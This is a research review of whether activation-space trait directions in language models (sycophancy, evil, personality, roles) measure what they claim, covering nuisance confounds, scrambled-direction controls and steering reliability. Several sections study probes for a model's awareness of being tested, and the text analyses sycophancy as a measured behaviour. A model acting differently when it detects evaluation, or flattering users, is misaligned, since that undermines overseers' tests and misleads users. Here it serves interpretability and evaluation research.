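A direction can agree with a judge and still miss part of what people mean by the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for such gaps in the texts from which they extracted directions for evil and sycophancy at many points in OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. A language model labelled the aspects of the trait that each text showed.

For evil, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm in the service of an ideal, and sadism. Harm from wounded egos or ideals was rare at every stage. For sycophancy, they looked for emotional validation of the user, reluctance to address problems directly, and acceptance of a mistaken premise. Emotional validation was rare, so the sycophancy direction comes mainly from evasive replies and replies that accept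 false premises. It might not detect a model that constantly reassures its users. The researchers think their prompts partly explain which aspects appear, so different questions could produce a different mixture.

The mixture also changed during training. Sadism became more common early on, while indirectness declined throughout. Directions with the same name from two checkpoints may therefore measure somewhat different versions of the trait. The increase in sadism also occurred in a second model, Apertus-8B, but the decline in indirectness did not.

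### Which behaviour should a direction predict?

Questionnaires and behaviour can give different results for the same trait, which makes it hard to treat behaviour as the true criterion and other measures as substitutes. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, gave eight open-weight models questionnaires about values and personality. They also measured how likely each model was to give various responses to real users' questions. Earlier research had linked these responses to the same values and traits. Rankings of a model's values or traits were similar across two questionnaires, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but the correlations between questionnaires and response probabilities averaged only 0.11 to 0.31.

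Song and colleagues argue that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can give consistent and socially desirable answers. If so, calibrating a direction against a questionnaire would reproduce the questionnaire's faults.

The measure of behaviour has problems too. In the largest Qwen2.5 model, the value that an item was about explained 72% of the variation in questionnaire answers but only 7% of the variation in response probabilities, compared with about 23% and 4% for random labels. Across all the models, responses expressing the same value were no more alike in probability than expected by chance. Models may lack stable values, or response probabilities may be a poor way to measure them. If they are a poor measure, they would correlate weakly even with a perfect one. A trait direction that fails to predict these probabilities is therefore not necessarily invalid.

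Agreement also depends on which behaviour is tested. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task, such as how carefully they planned to play a card game, and then had them do the task in the same conversation. In tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the answers correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40, while answers to general personality questions had correlations close to zero. They note that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour. It would be unreasonable to reject a general sycophancy direction because it correlates at 0.20 with one sycophancy test. A fairer criterion would average over many situations.

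When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the relationship between the answers and the behaviour collapsed for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour wasn't consistent between conversations, so no measure of a lasting tendency could have predicted it well. Implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent, so it would be a much better test of whether a direction measures something lasting.

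Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement between self-reports and behaviour when models played dozens of different people (*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*). They measured six personality characteristics through a questionnaire, choices in imagined scenarios, and judged free-text answers. The questionnaire's average correlation with the other two measures ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the measure and the set of people. In 63% to 75% of comparisons, different measures of the same characteristic agreed more than measures of different characteristics, which is only moderate discriminant evidence. Each simulated person came with a description or a past conversation in the prompt, so all three measures depended on the same material. The high correlations show that models can act out a description consistently,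 but they are little evidence of how a model behaves without one.

The right criterion therefore depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a direction to find flattering texts can compare its scores with independent human ratings of those texts. To claim that one model is more sycophantic than another, the researcher needs to observe how both models answer many users' questions, in separate conversations and without instructions to flatter. No single behaviour would be an adequate criterion for a claim about a model's happiness, so the researcher would have to rely on a set of connected predictions, of which there are still very few.

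A direction could eventually measure a trait better than the judge researchers first tested it against. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers replaced touch as the standard because they made other observations more regular, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. A sycophancy direction could likewise replace the judge if it predicted how a model treats new users more accurately than the judge's ratings do.

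## Does the direction respond to things other than the trait?

A direction's scores can match a judge's ratings of sycophancy and still change with friendliness, length or format. Researchers can use Campbell and Fiske's matrix to look for this contamination in the correlations between measures. A more direct test is to change one nuisance attribute, hold the trait constant, and see whether the score changes. It often does, even when the direction separates trait from no-trait examples almost perfectly. Balancing nuisance attributes across the examples fixes much of this, but only for the attributes a researcher has thought of.

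### Why accuracy can't settle the question

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof that accuracy can't rule out this problem. Let T be 1 if a text shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be 1 or 0 for a nuisance attribute in the same way. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Every trait example scores at least 1 on s₂, and every no-trait example scores at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1. But if N changes and T doesn't, only s₂ changes.

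Suppose a score meant to measure whether restaurant reviews praise the service adds 1 when a review praises the service, but also adds 0.8 when it praises the food. Reviews that don't praise the service score 0 or 0.8, and those that do score 1 or 1.8, so any threshold between 0.8 and 1 sorts them perfectly by service. Average scores can still rank restaurants in the wrong order. If half of one restaurant's reviews praise the service and all of them praise the food, its average is 1.3. If 80% of another restaurant's reviews praise the service and 20% praise the food, its average is only 0.96, even though its reviews praise the service more often.

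### Equally accurate scores that behave differently

Klein then measured how much this matters in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The experiment had four settings, each with a target and a nuisance attribute. In restaurant reviews, the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. In the other two settings, the target was negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, and the nuisance was either negation ("not", "never") or first-person wording.

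For each setting and model, Klein computed 70 scores, using the difference of means and two kinds of regression at seven layers. Target and nuisance went together in 90% of the training examples. Klein then used new texts edited to change only the nuisance. People made the restaurant edits, and a language model made the others, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models checked that the target had stayed the same. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how much a score moves when neither attribute changes.

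The table covers only the scores that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. A shift of 0 means the nuisance edit had no net effect on the score, and a shift of 1 means it moved the score as far as changing the target would.

| Target / nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | Shift from nuisance edits, Qwen | Shift from nuisance edits, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
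| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative sentiment / negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative sentiment / first person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Rewriting only the comments about food moved Qwen's "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. The typical effect of a placebo edit was 0.01 to 0.06. More accurate scores weren't consistently more or less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

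Checking that a score responds to its target also doesn't show whether it responds to other things. Every highly accurate service score responded close to fully to edits that changed the service comments, but their responses to food edits ranged from near zero to 0.89.

An additional test used online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. After training on examples where the two were correlated, the most accurate toxicity scores were usually higher for harmless comments about these groups than for toxic comments that mentioned neither.

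The exact sizes of the shifts are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 86 of the restaurant edits passed both checks. Two other language models classified 12% to 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits as faulty, mostly because the edit had changed the opinion or its strength. The placebo edits were also smaller than the human rewrites of restaurant reviews, so some of the food effect could come from changing more text, but this is unlikely to explain a shift of 0.54 or more.

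### What correlated examples do to the direction

The difference of means makes the cause easy to see. Suppose the trait adds a vector u to an activation and the nuisance adds a vector w. Let ρ be the share of trait examples that have the nuisance, and also the share of no-trait examples that lack it. Subtracting the averages gives

v = u + (2ρ − 1)w

At ρ = 0.5 the nuisance is equally common on both sides and cancels. At ρ = 0.9, v contains 0.8w.

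Even with ρ = 0.5, the score can respond to the nuisance if u and w point in similar directions. If they have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, and k stands for 2ρ − 1, then changing the nuisance moves the score by this fraction of the trait's own effect:

(c + k) / (1 + ck)

| ρ | Trait and nuisance at right angles (c = 0) | Overlapping (c = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
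| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Klein found both effects. With balanced training examples, the nuisance edits had almost no net effect in the biographies and the Amazon reviews, but in the restaurant reviews they still shifted the most accurate scores on Qwen by 0.02 to 0.28. The service and food directions in the restaurant reviews had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, presumably because both include something like general approval. This overlap approximately predicted how strongly a balanced difference of means responded to food. Logistic regression, which trains a classifier, was much less affected than the difference of means.

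A direction can respond to an attribute that is correlated with the trait in the training sample, even if the two are unrelated elsewhere. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews (68% and 66%), while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. But when Klein paired each with negative sentiment 90% of the time, the typical shift was larger for first-person wording (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06). A researcher therefore can't dismiss a nuisance attribute because it seems unrelated to the trait.

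### Tone, agreement and format in contrast pairs

Contrast pairs can have stronger correlations than Klein's examples. If a language model writes sycophantic and candid replies to the same question, perhaps 80% of the sycophantic replies and 30% of the candid ones will be warm in tone. The direction then contains half of the warmth vector. If researchers instruct the model to be "warm and flattering" on one side and "blunt" on the other, ρ is close to 1, and averaging will not separate sycophancy from warmth. Researchers could estimate the size of the problem by comparing the tone, length and politeness of the two sides.

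Agreement is harder to deal with because it is part of what sycophancy means. A model agrees both when it accepts a user's false claim and when it confirms a true one. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind of agreement at every layer. The two directions were nearly identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell below 0.2 in middle layers. A sycophancy direction from an early layer would therefore give high scores to a model that correctly tells users they are right. The direction for sycophantic praise was nearly perpendicular to both at all depths, so a contrast that mixes praise with agreement combines behaviors that the model represents separately.

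A direction meant to track awareness of being tested could instead respond to format, because benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, and ordinary requests don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests of similar length. When a language model rewrote some of the users' requests in benchmark format, without mentioning any test, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout and not to style.

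### How well does a meaningless direction score?

Nuisance attributes can also make the test set too easy. Noël examined the 400 prompts that several studies have used to score awareness of being tested. Half are synthetic multiple-choice questions and half are real user requests. A classifier that only counts words separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. The most useful words included "choice", "choices" and "would" for the multiple-choice questions, and "write", "message" and "me" for the user requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

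The word counter's score of 0.993 means that any direction related to format or source will score well on this test set, whether or not it has anything to do with being tested. It doesn't show that counting words works better than reading activations, because the word counter learned from labelled prompts in this test set, while the trait directions came from other prompts.

Noël therefore asked how well a direction would score if it had no consistent relation to the trait. The control reuses the material from Manek's study, which Noël had reanalysed:

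1. For each of the 204 contrasting questions, take the difference between the activations for the two answers, as in the original method.
2. Flip a coin for each question, and reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads.
3. Average the differences. The result comes from the same model and the same prompts, but it no longer points consistently from one side of the contrast to the other.
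4. Score this direction on the 400 test prompts in exactly the same way as the real one.
5. Repeat with new coin flips 200 times, and compare the real score with the average and spread of the results.

The scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Each score is the distance of an AUROC from 0.5, so the published score of 0.190 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69. Scrambled directions for that model averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on which of two prompt formats in the released code Noël used. For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was clearly above the scrambled average with one format (0.148) but barely above it with the other (0.206). None of the four models had a published score that exceeded the scrambled average by two standard deviations with both formats.

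A meaningless direction scores this well partly because the score counts separation in either direction and uses the best layer, and both choices let chance raise the score. If a scrambled direction is typically 0.10 from chance at any one layer, with normally distributed scores, the best of four independent layers would average about 0.18 from chance. A published score should therefore be compared with the score of a scrambled direction at its best layer, not with 0.5.

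The rest of the explanation is that the two halves of the test set differ in many ways. If they differed along a single direction among thousands, a random direction would be nearly perpendicular to it and would hardly separate them. Noël found that the difference between the halves is large enough, relative to the variation within them, for a random direction to reach an AUROC of about 0.60 at one layer. A formula based on the sizes of that difference and that variation predicts 0.57, but it doesn't correctly predict which models score higher.

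A model may still have a representation of being tested even if the direction fails this control. This test set can't provide much evidence of one, but prompts with matched formats might. The problem seems to extend beyond awareness of being tested. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, some involving refusal of harmful requests, only 3 directions beat their scrambled versions by two standard deviations. The refusal results are less informative because the real directions scored close to the maximum and had little room to do better.

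Subtracting the control score isn't a complete fix. When Noël expressed scores as standard deviations above the scrambled average, the reliability coefficient for comparing models rose from 0.12 to 0.48. But two of the four Qwen2.5 models averaged below zero, so the corrected scores were more consistent partly because some trait directions consistently scored lower than meaningless ones.

### Overlap between traits

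Sometimes the nuisance attribute is another trait, or something that a whole set of traits shares. In Sampedro Mazon and colleagues' study, the component shared by all six role directions makes up 36% to 76% of their squared length in Qwen and 65% to 84% in Llama.

Much of the shared component could come from the default prompt's activation, which all six directions subtract. If the model represented the six roles and its default persona as seven equally long, mutually perpendicular vectors, the roles would have nothing in common. Any two role directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and 58% of each one's squared length would lie along their average. Some of the observed shares are above 58% and others are below it, so a large shared component doesn't require the roles themselves to be similar.

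If this explanation is right, the shared component roughly represents "not the default assistant". Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest checking it against a direction for the default persona from *The Assistant Axis* (2026). *The Assistant Axis* also used the persona-vector pipeline to extract directions for 240 traits, and looked for the main dimensions along which they vary.

The shared component contributes little to making a role recognisable. Steering Qwen with the whole direction raised the share of answers that a judge rated as fully in role by 22.8 percentage points. The role-specific part alone raised it by 16.9 points, the shared part by 4.4, and a random direction by 2.4. A score along the whole direction therefore largely measures something other than the particular role.

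Removing the shared part widened the angle between the mergers lawyer and the professor of corporate law from 37 to 76 degrees in Llama, and from about 50 to 78 degrees in one layer of Qwen. Some of this increase is automatic, because subtracting the average of six vectors from each of them leaves remainders that add up to zero. If the remainders are equally long, the cosine similarities between them must average −0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees. Compared with that angle, the two legal roles are still unusually close, as one would expect.

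Personality directions overlap too, even though they usually come from two opposite instructions and so don't share a default prompt. Feng and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports 0.68 between extraversion and openness and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. There, the four more desirable traits all have positive similarities with each other and negative ones with neuroticism. This would happen if every direction included a general impression of a well-adjusted person, as in the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty. The overlap between outgoing and careless doesn't fit this explanation, so more specific associations must also contribute.

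### Is the overlap an error?

Feng and colleagues think these correlations reflect associations and stereotypes in the text the model learned from, rather than flaws in the directions. This is plausible, because *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* found that similarities between directions closely followed the correlations in people's ratings of fictional characters. A method that forced calm and dependable to be unrelated would misrepresent how they are related in the model, and perhaps in most people's minds.

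A direction that accurately captures a stereotype can still be a bad measure of a person or a text. For example, if a nervous employee never misses a deadline, her dependability score shouldn't drop because she sounds nervous. Under Klein's criterion, two traits may be correlated, but the score for one shouldn't depend on the other when the first is held fixed. To apply this, a researcher would write texts about people who are calm and dependable, calm and careless, nervous and dependable, and nervous and careless. The score should separate dependable from careless people equally well in the calm and nervous groups, and it shouldn't change much between calm and nervous people who are equally dependable.

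The hardest test uses only texts where the two traits conflict. In Klein's restaurant reviews, some of the most accurate service scores had an AUROC of 0.44 on these texts, meaning they ranked reviews with bad service and good food above those with good service and bad food slightly more often than not.

Cosine similarity alone doesn't show how serious an overlap is. In Feng and colleagues' results, the directions for nervous and careless have a similarity of 0.60, but steering Qwen to sound nervous raised its nervousness rating by 83.8 points and its carelessness rating by only 15.4. A side effect 18% as large as the intended effect may be acceptable for giving a chatbot a personality, but it would be a problem for an auditor who reports that a model has become more careless.

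Sometimes a direction responds to another attribute because that attribute is part of the trait. A compassion direction that didn't respond to warmth at all would be missing part of compassion, but warmth may be a nuisance attribute for sycophancy, since a cold reply can also flatter. The researcher can't determine this from the data, and has to define what the trait includes before testing whether the direction responds to anything else.

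### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to match the two sides of each contrast pair. Heidari and colleagues kept the task the same within each of their 16 pairs and matched the prompts in style, length and topic, so that only the wording about evaluation or ordinary use differed. This controls for the attributes they matched, and they consider it unlikely that the direction captures unrelated features. In one model, however, the direction still scored benchmark questions as less test-like than real conversations. Matching also makes the examples narrower. For example, the direction from Ribeiro and colleagues' single-bug pairs did badly on ordinary incorrect programs.

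Balancing lets the nuisance vary, but equally on both sides. Panickssery and colleagues did this by making "A" the matching answer in half of their questions. If the examples already exist, a researcher can get the same result by computing one difference of means among the warm replies and another among the cold ones, then averaging the two. This requires some replies of every combination, and cold sycophantic ones may be rare. The number of combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no nuisance attribute, so five attributes give 32 combinations on each side of the contrast.

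When Devbunova added reformatted user requests and conversational evaluation prompts to the training data, the share of reformatted requests that the probe labelled as evaluations fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the share of conversational evaluation prompts it labelled correctly rose from 0% to 100%. This removed format as a cue, but I would be cautious about concluding that the probe had learned to recognise evaluations. It may have learned to tell the sources of the prompts apart instead. The conversational prompts were opening lines from a single dataset of everyday dialogues, which contain little to suggest a test, and all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats. The probe also labelled none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations.

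A direction derived from balanced examples can have a lower AUROC than one derived from correlated examples. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the best AUROC on Qwen was 0.966 with correlated examples and 0.924 with balanced ones. Each figure comes from test data with the same mixture as the training data, so the food comments contributed to the 0.966. The lower AUROC isn't evidence that the balanced direction measures service less well.

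A researcher can also compute a direction n for the nuisance and remove it from the trait direction:

v′ = v − (v·n / ‖n‖²) n

Klein applied this idea before fitting a logistic regression, and then chose among all the scores by how well they did on development examples where target and nuisance conflicted. The results for Qwen were:

| Target / nuisance | Shift with the most accurate score | Shift after removal and selection | Loss of AUROC |
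|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.007 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Negative sentiment / negation | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Negative sentiment / first person | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Removing the nuisance did very little harm, although the loss rose to about 0.035 for the toxic comments. Removal was incomplete, since a food edit still moved the service score a third of the way to the opposite class. The method needs labels for the nuisance, but not edited texts.

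Removal can discard more of a direction when it overlaps heavily with the one being removed. At a cosine similarity of 0.75, only 44% of its squared length remains. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that forcing all five personality directions to be perpendicular substantially weakened their steering effects. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports better results from training the directions one after another, so that each accounts for the changes made by the earlier ones. The resulting directions were close to perpendicular and could control several traits independently. This is useful for steering, but it doesn't show that each direction still measures the whole trait. The order may matter too, because removing calm from dependable gives a different pair of directions from removing dependable from calm.

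All these methods require the researcher to identify the nuisance variable first. Noël's word counter could help find candidates, because it lists the words that best separate the two sides. Running it on the contrast pairs as well as the test set would take little effort, and if "choices" or "wonderful" topped the list, the researcher would know what to balance next.

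## Does successful steering show that the direction is the right one?

Successful steering shows that changing activations along a direction can change the measured behaviour. It doesn't show that the model uses that direction without steering, or that scores along it measure the trait accurately. Failed steering is also only weak evidence against a direction, because a direction that measures a trait well may be a poor way to change it.

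### Why researchers count steering as evidence

A high AUROC shows only that two groups of texts differ along a direction, and that difference might not affect what the model writes. In a steering experiment, the researcher adds a vector along the direction to the activations and leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged, so the vector must cause any systematic change in the output. If replies become more sycophantic, the direction has some causal role in sycophancy.

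Almost any vector will change the output if it is large enough, so a steering experiment needs a control. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points among wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again. Random directions raised it by only 1 to 9 points at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The trait direction had much less effect on wrong answers that the models gave consistently, but random directions showed the same difference at greater strengths, so this difference is little evidence that the trait direction is the right one.

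A direction can also have effects that random directions don't, without producing the trait. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered models with directions for mathematical concepts. At a high strength, 94% of the words were connectives such as "So" and "Therefore", which random directions did not produce. In a milder case, steering raised the text's score along the concept's own direction by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge rated the steered and unsteered texts "same" in 95% to 98% of comparisons. Scoring the text with the same direction used to steer it would therefore have indicated a success that the judge did not detect.

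The judge's trait rating isn't enough either. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when they used prompting instead. Steering also raised hallucination ratings by over 60 points relative to prompting. Some of that rise could come from damaged text, because a model that no longer answers the question will probably make more false statements.

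Success can also depend on how one measures the trait. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered the same model towards emotions such as joy and anger. With one set of vectors, added at all layers, 72.7% of the model's open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion, but it chose that emotion in only 1.7% of multiple-choice questions about its current state. With another set, added at only two middle layers, the figures were 74.5% and 98.6%. The open-ended test alone would have made the two sets look about equally good.

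### Stable directions that barely steer

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested whether their occupational-role directions, which were very stable across repeated extractions, could also make a model take on a role. They rescaled each direction relative to the model's typical activation and added it while the model generated its answer. They had used separate questions to choose the strength that worked best while keeping the text coherent. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and a judge gave it full marks for the role.

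The table gives changes in percentage points. Role specificity is the rise in success on the intended role's rubric minus the average rise on the other five roles' rubrics.

| Model | Temperature | Strength | Role direction | Random direction | Role specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 | 0.3 | +16.3 | +0.9 | +18.2 |
| Qwen | 0.5 | 0.3 | +19.1 | +0.7 | +19.4 |
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.3 | +22.8 | +2.4 | +24.7 |
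| Qwen | 1.5 | 0.1 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +3.5 |
| Llama | 0 | 0.5 | +7.0 | −0.9 | +9.0 |
| Llama | 0.5 | 0.2 | +1.1 | −1.9 | +2.4 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −1.1 | +4.1 |

At temperature 1, steering raised Qwen's success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. The random directions had no detectable effect in any row, so adding a vector of that size isn't enough to produce the gain. The high specificity also rules out a general improvement in style, which would have raised success on all six rubrics. A judge who didn't know the intended role picked it from the six roles in 36.9% of steered answers, compared with 17.0% of unsteered ones. But the specific effect varied widely between roles, from 3.3 to 50.0 points.

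Steering never clearly beat a prompt that assigned the role. On Qwen at temperature 1, the two were about equal on questions outside the role's field (27.3% for steering and 25.6% for prompting), but prompting did much better on questions inside it (55.6% for steering and 80.0% for prompting). On Llama, prompting led by 19 to 20 points overall. The directions come from the difference the role prompt makes to activations, so if they captured all of that difference, adding them should reproduce the prompt's effect. The gap suggests that the direction, or this way of adding it, misses part of what the prompt does. Bas and Novak similarly found that steering roughly matched prompting for personality traits (90.8 for steering and 87.9 for prompting, out of 100) but did much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 and 89.1), which takes specific knowledge.

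On Llama, steering had a detectable effect only at temperature 0. Temperature may not be the whole reason, because steering was also stronger there, at 0.5 compared with 0.2 at the higher temperatures. Stronger steering at those temperatures made the text too incoherent. The effect on Qwen also disappeared when the strength had to be limited to 0.1 to keep the text coherent. In a wider search over layers and strengths, steering raised the average role rating in 37 of 70 combinations on Qwen and in none of 103 on Llama.

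Weak steering doesn't show that Llama's role directions are wrong. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built a direction for answering in French in the same way. It made Qwen write coherent French but failed on Llama at every strength, although Llama almost certainly represents French. They also point out that Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model successfully by contrasting two opposite instructions, so the weak steering may be specific to their own setup.

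### Different directions can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't single out one direction even when it works perfectly. Their argument concerns logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. For a small steering strength α,

change in logits ≈ αJv

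where J is a matrix that gives how much each logit changes when each number in the activation changes. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, however long v₀ is. The set of all such vectors v₀ is the null space of J.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the later layers don't use the third. Adding (3, 4, 0) or (3, 4, 12) then has the same effect on the output, although the two directions are 67 degrees apart. A text at (5, 5, 0) scores 7.0 along the first direction and 2.7 along the second, while a text at (1, 1, 10) scores 1.4 and 9.8. The texts therefore rank in opposite orders along the two directions, and steering at this layer can't show which order is right. The difference of means could easily return (3, 4, 12) if the trait prompts also had an unusual layout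 that changed the third number without affecting what the model wrote.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show how many such vectors a real model has. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that they make up most of the activation space, because activations vary along few directions over 200 prompts. This doesn't show which directions the output responds to, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified that the two are connected.

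*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured the output's sensitivity more directly in four models. In any one context, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. This supports the idea that many changes to a direction have little effect. But the sensitive directions differed between contexts, so a vector with no effect after one prompt could have a clear effect after another. Random directions also affected the output. The difference of means had only 90% more effect than a random direction of the same length, so a random direction is not a good stand-in for a null-space vector.

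### Could the experiments have detected a difference?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on five traits in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed v from 50 contrast pairs, added a random vector at right angles to it, and compared the outputs from steering with each direction. Across 100 test prompts, the average difference in trait ratings was 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. If the ratings were independent, two identical conditions would differ by chance alone by about 0.11, so the test showed almost no difference.

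The size of the added vector could explain this result. It had length 1, whereas v was an ordinary difference of means, and the paper doesn't report rescaling v to match. If v had length 10, the new direction would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the old one, and they would appear equivalent under any method. With equal lengths, the similarity would be 0.71, which would make the test much more informative.

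The steering may also have been too weak to reveal a difference between the two directions. The tables compare the directions with each other, not with an unsteered model, so they don't show how much either one changed the trait ratings. If neither changed them, the two would look equivalent however different they were. This is a particular worry for a second test, which compared the difference of means with a principal component. The two sentiment directions for Llama were substantially opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but still counted as equivalent because the ratings differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Weak effects from both directions would explain this more simply than strong effects that happened to match.

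In a test on new sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifier's greater variance on these traits. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make a given difference look smaller.

The paper's appendix has a better test, in which the added vector was as long as v and the outcome was the distance between logits. Steering clearly moved the logits here. The results for formality were:

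| Comparison | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No steering and v | 43.7 | 119.1 |
| v and v plus a vector at right angles | 40.9 | 64.4 |
| v and a random vector | 57.8 | 136.6 |

Across the five traits, adding the extra vector changed the logits 85% to 105% as much as the original steering on Qwen and 54% to 84% as much on Llama. A vector in the null space would have had no effect, so these directions were not equivalent.

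The paper instead emphasises that the second row is always smaller than the third, but this would happen even if the vectors were unrelated. Adding a vector to v only adds that vector's effect, while replacing v with a random vector adds the random vector's effect and removes v's. If the two effects are equally large and at right angles, the ratio of the second row to the third is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Qwen ratios range from 0.67 to 0.73.

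These experiments therefore don't establish that very different directions have similar steering effects. Braun's seven prompt types provide better evidence for this, because they produced distinct directions whose steering success was correlated across behaviours.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer, on the 36 question sets described earlier. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

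Suppose steering raises the difference by 3 on half the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average effect is +1, but steering moves half the answers in the wrong direction.

An earlier paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024), suggests one cause. They found that biases unrelated to the concept can contribute substantially to the effect on individual inputs. For example, a direction that includes a preference for answering "A" would help steering on questions where "A" matches the behaviour and hinder it where "B" does.

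Shafran and Geva offer a more general explanation. They measured a concept by the total probability p of the next tokens that express it, and showed that a small push along v changes this probability by approximately

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the logits overall. Responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the total probability of the concept's tokens, so it is small when those tokens are very unlikely or nearly certain. Alignment is the correlation, across possible next tokens, between whether a token expresses the concept and how much the push raises its logit.

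With a capacity of 2 and an alignment of 0.3, the probability of a concept that starts at 0.5 would rise by about 0.30, while that of a concept that starts at 0.01 would rise by only 0.06. If alignment fell to −0.1 in another context, the same vector would lower the first concept's probability by 0.10.

In 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The direction that best promoted a concept also changed a lot with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. If this holds for traits like sycophancy, no fixed direction could be right for steering every reply. But a list of words can identify these concepts, whereas sycophancy may only become clear over several sentences. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis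 for Language Model Steering* (2026) also attributes erratic steering to geometry that differs between inputs, though it still assumes that concepts are linear.

### Can the contrast pairs predict whether steering will work?

Researchers disagree about whether activations can be used to predict which directions will steer well. In the experiments by Braun and colleagues, close agreement among the pair differences and little overlap between the two groups were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

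*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found the same on 38 multiple-choice datasets and six models. It defined steerability as how fast the preference for the matching answer rises with steering strength. The best predictor was the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two groups. This correlated with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

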